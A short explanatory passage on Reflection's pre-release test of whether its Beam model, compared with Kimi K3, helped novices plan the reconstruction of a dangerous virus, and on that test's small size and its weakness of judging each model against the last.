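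Before releasing its Beam model in November 2026, the AI company Reflection compared how much Beam and an existing model, Kimi K3, helped novices write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The trial was small, its results were not statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Comparing a model with a rival also has a weakness, because if each new model only has to be about as helpful as the last one, the help available to an attacker can rise a little with every release without any company failing its test. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.
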